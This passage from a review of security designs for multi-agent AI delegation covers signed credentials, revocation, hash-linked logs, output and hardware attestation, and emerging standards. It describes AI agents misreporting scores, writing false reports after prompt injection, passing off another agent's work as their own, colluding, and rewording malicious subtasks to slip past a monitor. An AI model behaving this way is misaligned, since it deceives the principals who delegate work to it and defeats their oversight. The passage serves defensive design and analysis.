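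A central service, rather than the agents, signs these tokens. It checks each handoff and signs only if the handoff adds no authority. The service is ordinary software, not a language model, so nobody can persuade it to make an exception. But everyone in the chain has to trust it, which seems easier to arrange among government agencies than among competing companies.

Patil also tries to catch agents that misuse permitted actions. A language-processing model compares each subtask with the user's original request, a filter blocks any call to a tool that is not on the token's list, and a final check allows only certain types of output. Together these checks stopped all 150 attacks in one test. The comparison with the user's request is the weakest check. An off-the-shelf model detected 1.7 per cent of malicious subtasks, and training it on 190 examples raised this to 88.3 per cent, but 20 of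 23 carefully reworded attacks still got past it.

None of these checks would catch B's false score. A number between 0 and 1 is the type of output B is supposed to send, and Patil acknowledges that the final check misses manipulation within permitted types.

A similar difficulty arises in Patil's opening example, where an agent recommends refusing someone's benefits because of a misinterpreted laboratory value, after several agents have handled the medical records. The tokens can show who authorised a contractor's agent to retrieve those records, but they do not by themselves show which agent misread the value, because they record permissions and purposes, not how each agent understood the data.

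### Limits written into the credential

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on each agent's authority in its identity card, which a registry signs. The card states the agent's public key and the most it may ever be allowed to do. An agent can obtain a card for a helper only if the helper's permissions are a subset of its own and the helper's card expires no later than its own. Because the card is signed, a badly configured policy can block legitimate requests but cannot add permissions.

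These guarantees depend on an honest registry and on each agent's *kernel*, protected software that holds the agent's secret key and signs for the agent. Zou and colleagues present an architecture and leave performance tests and detailed proofs to later papers.

The scheme for helpers does not cover the link between B and C. A helper's card inherits its parent's *tenant*, the customer account under which the agent runs, and Zou and colleagues state that delegation between tenants is impossible. B could create helpers inside its own company, but to work with C it would have to open a session. The session's permissions are those that both agents hold, minus any that the responding agent's policy excludes. Neither agent can therefore exceed its own card, but A's instructions for this task might be narrower than both cards.

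InterSAGE also has each agent keep a signed, hash-linked log of its actions. An attacker who takes over C's language model cannot rewrite earlier entries, because the kernel holds the key. But the log records database query results under C's signature, not the database's, so if C's operator is dishonest and controls the kernel, it could record rows the database never sent. It could also keep two logs and show them to different people. PeerReview's witnesses would detect this by comparing signed entries. Zou and colleagues suggest periodically publishing the log's latest hash where stronger protection is needed.

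### Cutting off a branch

If B turns out to be compromised, every agent B has passed authority to is suspect too. In InterSAGE, revoking an agent's card also invalidates the cards of its helpers, their helpers, and so on. If B has ten helpers and each of those has ten more, revoking B's card disables all 110 helpers.

How quickly this takes effect depends on how often the agents check. Patil sets three levels:

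- **High-risk tools** check with the central service before every call, so a revoked agent can make no further calls.
- **Medium-risk tools** check at regular intervals. If the interval is 30 seconds and the agent makes two calls a second, it can make up to 60 more.
- **Low-risk tools** do not check, and auditors look for unauthorised calls afterwards.

The strictest level favours safety over liveness, because nobody can use a high-risk tool while the service is unreachable.

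Revocation also requires someone to notice that an agent is compromised and withdraw its credentials. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers the period before then, when every credential in the chain is still valid. It distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A security alert about one agent reduces what the agents above and below it may do on the affected task. If C has read malicious instructions while working on A's analysis, B may lose some permissions for that analysis but can still serve its other clients. If the required security information is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request.

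An alert about C is a trust report, and Khan and Syed assume that the alerts their system accepts are correct. A competitor whose alerts the system accepts could lie to get C's permissions restricted. If C is compromised but triggers no alert, it keeps its permissions.

### Signing the output and the link

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) starts from an investigation into a harmful output. The investigator wants to know which company released those exact bytes, and whether the company named as its client authorised the work.

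The operator's software hashes each output before release and signs a record containing the hash. The language model does not hold the key and cannot fill in any of the signed fields, so an attacker who hijacks the model cannot make it name another company as the source. The record also contains an expiry time, a random number that no other record should use, a reference to the record above it in the chain, called its *parent*, and its depth in the chain. A verifier then does the following:

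1. It looks up the operator's public key in a registry of approved operators and checks that nobody has revoked the key.
2. It checks the signature and the expiry time.
3. It hashes the output it received and compares the result with the hash in the record.
4. It rejects the record if it has seen the random number before.
5. It checks that the links between the records are correct and that the number of records matches the signed depth.

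The links are necessary because separate signatures would not show that a record is missing. If someone removed B's record from between A's and C's, the remaining signatures would still be valid. Liu and Yu compare three ways of linking the records:

- **Signed list.** Each record contains the hash of its parent, and the operator of the newer agent signs it.
- **Merkle chain.** Each record contains the top hash of a Merkle tree of all the records so far. Only the operator of the newer agent signs it. A verifier interested in a single earlier record could check it with a short inclusion proof.
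- **Co-signed graph.** If a link connects two companies, both must sign a statement that contains the hash of the parent record and every other field of the new one.

Liu and Yu generated 27,000 altered chains, for example by removing a middle record or moving one to another chain. Their verifier rejected every one in all three designs. They describe this as a test of their program, not of the underlying cryptography.

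### After a key is stolen

The designs differ once a thief has C's secret key. Suppose the thief publishes a false market report in C's name and wants it to look as if B, a well-known company, had ordered it. With the signed list, the thief puts the hash of one of B's public records in a new record and signs it with C's key. Every check succeeds, although B knows nothing about the report.

The Merkle chain fails in the same way, because the thief can recalculate the top hash and C's operator is again the only signer. Unlike Certificate Transparency, the chain has no public tree heads for others to compare. The co-signed graph also requires B's signature, which the thief cannot produce.

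| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's | Name B as the client without B's consent | Succeeds | Fails |
| B's | Change B's record after C has linked to it | Fails | Fails |
| One operator's | Rewrite the last part of the chain, if that operator signed all of it | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both B's and C's | Invent a link between B and C | Succeeds | Succeeds |

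The second attempt fails because C's signed record contains the hash of B's original. The last row also covers the case where B and C collude and nothing has been stolen.

The co-signed graph also protects B from a dishonest C that uses its own key to claim B as a client. It protects C as well, since B cannot later deny a link it has signed.

### What the records cost

Checking the links in a chain of depth five took 0.024 milliseconds on average for the signed list, 0.073 for the Merkle chain and 0.499 for the co-signed graph. These times exclude the other checks on each record.

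Liu and Yu also ran a live test on one laptop, in which one agent hired another, which then called a tool and wrote a short text with a small language model. Over 30 runs of each version, a task took an average of 771 milliseconds without records, 826 with the signed list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The signed list requires less work than the co-signed graph but took longer, so random variation probably explains part of these differences. The language model alone took 681 milliseconds. In a separate test on three cloud servers, creating the co-signed records took 3.7 milliseconds and checking them took 5.0, excluding time for encrypted connections and the model.

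The co-signed graph has a practical drawback: B's operator must be online to sign. If the operator refuses or does not answer in time, the handoff fails. In the live test, the client's operator signed only after the other agent had written its text, because the signed statement includes the hash of that text. A client could therefore let C do the work and then refuse to sign. C could protect itself by asking for a signed order before starting.

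### Evidence about bytes, not behaviour

Liu and Yu state that their records are meant for answering questions about evidence after an incident and are "not claims about agent behavior". If a malicious instruction leads C's model to write a false report, C's operator will sign that report like any other. The signature helps an investigator trace the false report later but does not prevent it.

If B misreports C's output, A can prove it by comparing B's signed output with C's, much as an auditor in PeerReview could by using B's log. But A may see only the records that B presents.

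B can even leave C out, perhaps to hide its supplier. It copies C's output, releases it under its own signature, and presents a chain that runs only from A to B. The depth is correct and every link is genuine, so the verifier can establish that the chain is authentic, but not that nobody else did the work.

The design also assumes a registry that admits only approved operators. Otherwise an attacker could register Sybil identities and have them sign each other's links.

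Approved participants can still be dishonest. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system in which agents from different organisations also keep signed, hash-linked records, and each organisation's certificate authority certifies its agents. According to the paper's security analysis, collusion between authorised agents can look like ordinary collaboration, so access rules alone can hardly prevent it. If C and B agree to report a score of 0.87 for data neither has checked, they break no access rule.

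### Checking which software is running

All these records depend on the software that signs them. Liu and Yu assume that an operator's software faithfully signs what it releases, but A has no way to see this software. *Hardware attestation* can help. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that isolates it from the operating system and from the company that owns the machine. The processor can also sign a statement about what is running there. If A wants to check B, the procedure is roughly this:

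1. A sends B a new random number.
2. B's processor signs the number together with a hash of the program in the protected area and details of the processor's own security settings.
3. A checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, and that the hash belongs to a program A is willing to accept.

The random number prevents B from reusing an old statement. If the accepted program also creates and keeps the signing key for B's outputs, A will notice when B's operator swaps in a program that signs invented results.

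The hash is useful only if A knows what the program does. If B keeps its software secret, A learns only that B is running some unknown program. As with replay, a program that A accepts can still give wrong answers. For example, a language model's hash stays the same when the model misreads a message or follows a hidden instruction.

The protection also depends on the hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this technology, describes an attack called Foreshadow, in which researchers extracted secret keys from the protected area of Intel processors. Someone who obtained a processor's attestation key could sign false statements about what that processor is running. The slowdown from using this protection seems manageable, since the survey reports that protecting a language model on Nvidia's H100 GPUs reduces throughput by 4 to 8 per cent.

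### Why two checks do not make a third

If A has checked B's program and B has checked C's, A still cannot conclude that C is running acceptable software.

B's program might compare C's hash with a list of approved programs that B's operator loads after start-up. If the hash that A checked covers B's program but not the list, A cannot tell from it what the list contains, and the list might include a version of C's software that A would reject. B's check may also be out of date, because C's operator could have since restarted the machine with different software. Or C may have passed the check on one machine and cleaned A's data on another.

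This is Christianson's objection to automatic trust in a new setting. A has good evidence about B, and B has some evidence about C, but B's evidence may not answer A's question. Forough and colleagues write that whether trust carries over depends on exactly what the statements cover, the delegation's terms, and whether anyone has authorized B to vouch for C. No current hardware supports this by itself, and nobody has proposed a complete set of rules that also covers revocation and outdated evidence. They call it one of the more basic open problems in the field.

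A can avoid the problem by checking C directly. It sends a random number through B, and C's processor signs it together with the hash of C's program and the public key that C uses for its outputs. A can then verify which program produced the cleaned data. B only relays the signed statement, so it can block it but not forge it. In Omega, a research system that the survey describes, agents similarly include evidence of their full software configuration in their messages, so that others can check them before working with them.

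A can check C directly only if B reveals that C is its supplier and A knows which versions of C's software are acceptable. If C has suppliers too, A must repeat the procedure for each of them.

### Who is responsible for checking

A often cannot check every agent itself, so someone has to decide who checks whom. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. In their example above, A monitors B and B monitors C, so each agent answers to the one that delegated work to it.

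How much A should check depends on how easily it can test the result and whether the result can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for making financial trades, deleting databases and sending emails than for writing a draft. This suggests that A could accept B's signed report on C for a draft of its market analysis, but should insist on C's own records before it places an order worth millions.

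Dividing responsibility link by link can let a request's meaning change along the chain, and valid signatures may conceal the change. In organisation research, a person's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that today's AI agents have a wide one, because they comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent may act as an "unthinking router". Suppose A asks B to remove "customers who left", meaning those who closed their accounts. B passes this on as "inactive customers", and C removes everyone who bought nothing last month. Each handoff was authorised, and each agent can show that it did what its client asked.

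They propose building agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and then question it or ask a human. They add that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a more capable one, as junior staff sometimes are with senior colleagues, and that language models' tendency to please makes this worse. C might therefore notice the mistake but not point it out.

### What the standards require

Most of this is not yet part of the protocols that agents use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. According to Zou and colleagues, its published security guidance focuses on encrypted web connections and OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. The guidance does not standardise delegation chains. Forough and colleagues add that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents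 to tools, includes hardware attestation.

An encrypted connection shows A that it is talking to B's server, and an OAuth token shows that B may use a certain service. Neither contains anything about C. Liu and Yu ran their live test over A2A and MCP, so designers can add the missing records without replacing these protocols.

There is some evidence that the gap makes MCP systems less secure. Any MCP server can claim any permissions, and a system connected to several servers mixes their outputs without recording which server each came from. A security analysis that Forough and colleagues cite tested 847 attack scenarios and found that MCP's design raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23 to 41 per cent compared with similar systems that did not use it.

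Several organisations are working on standards:

- **Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).** Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed a framework that one of the IETF's working groups has adopted and continued under a new name. It is still a draft. Kasselman (2026) gives its aim as using existing standards and identifying the gaps.
- **Linux Foundation.** In June 2026 it announced its intention to launch the Agent Name Service, which would tie an agent's identity to the internet's existing system of domain names, according to Digital Identity NZ's *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure* (2026).
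- **NIST.** The agency published a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses. In the autumn it was still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to identify an agent and establish who delegated a task to it, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports. Most respondents preferred extending existing standards to starting afresh.

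A name service, like a website's certificate, can help A confirm that an agent belongs to C's company, but it doesn't help A judge whether C cleans data well.

Deployment lags behind the designs. MCP software, which connects agents to tools, is already widespread, with more than 97 million downloads a month in early 2026 according to surveys cited by Zou and colleagues. But in a survey of 285 IT and security professionals cited by Patil, only 23 per cent had a formal strategy for agents' identities. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably ensure, from end to end, that every important action is traceable to a human, stays within what that human delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

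### False reports that each mechanism can and cannot stop

| Mechanism | Prevents | Makes traceable | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that can only shrink | B granting C more than A allowed | Who granted each permission | False statements about work within the permissions |
| Hash-linked records | Undetected changes to a chain, or removal of a middle record | Which operator signed each step | B presenting C's work as its own in a new chain |
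| Signed outputs | B altering C's output and passing it off as the original | B's summary contradicting C's output, if A obtains both | False content written by C; outputs that B withholds |
| Links signed by both companies | C, or a thief with C's key, naming B as its client without consent | B's later denial that it hired C | Collusion between B and C |
| Revocation of a branch | Further use of withdrawn authority, once the tools check | Which agents received authority through B | Reports that A has already acted on; false security alerts |
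| Hardware attestation of B | B's operator secretly running a different program | Which program produced an output, if the attestation covers the signing key | Wrong answers from the right program; what C is running |
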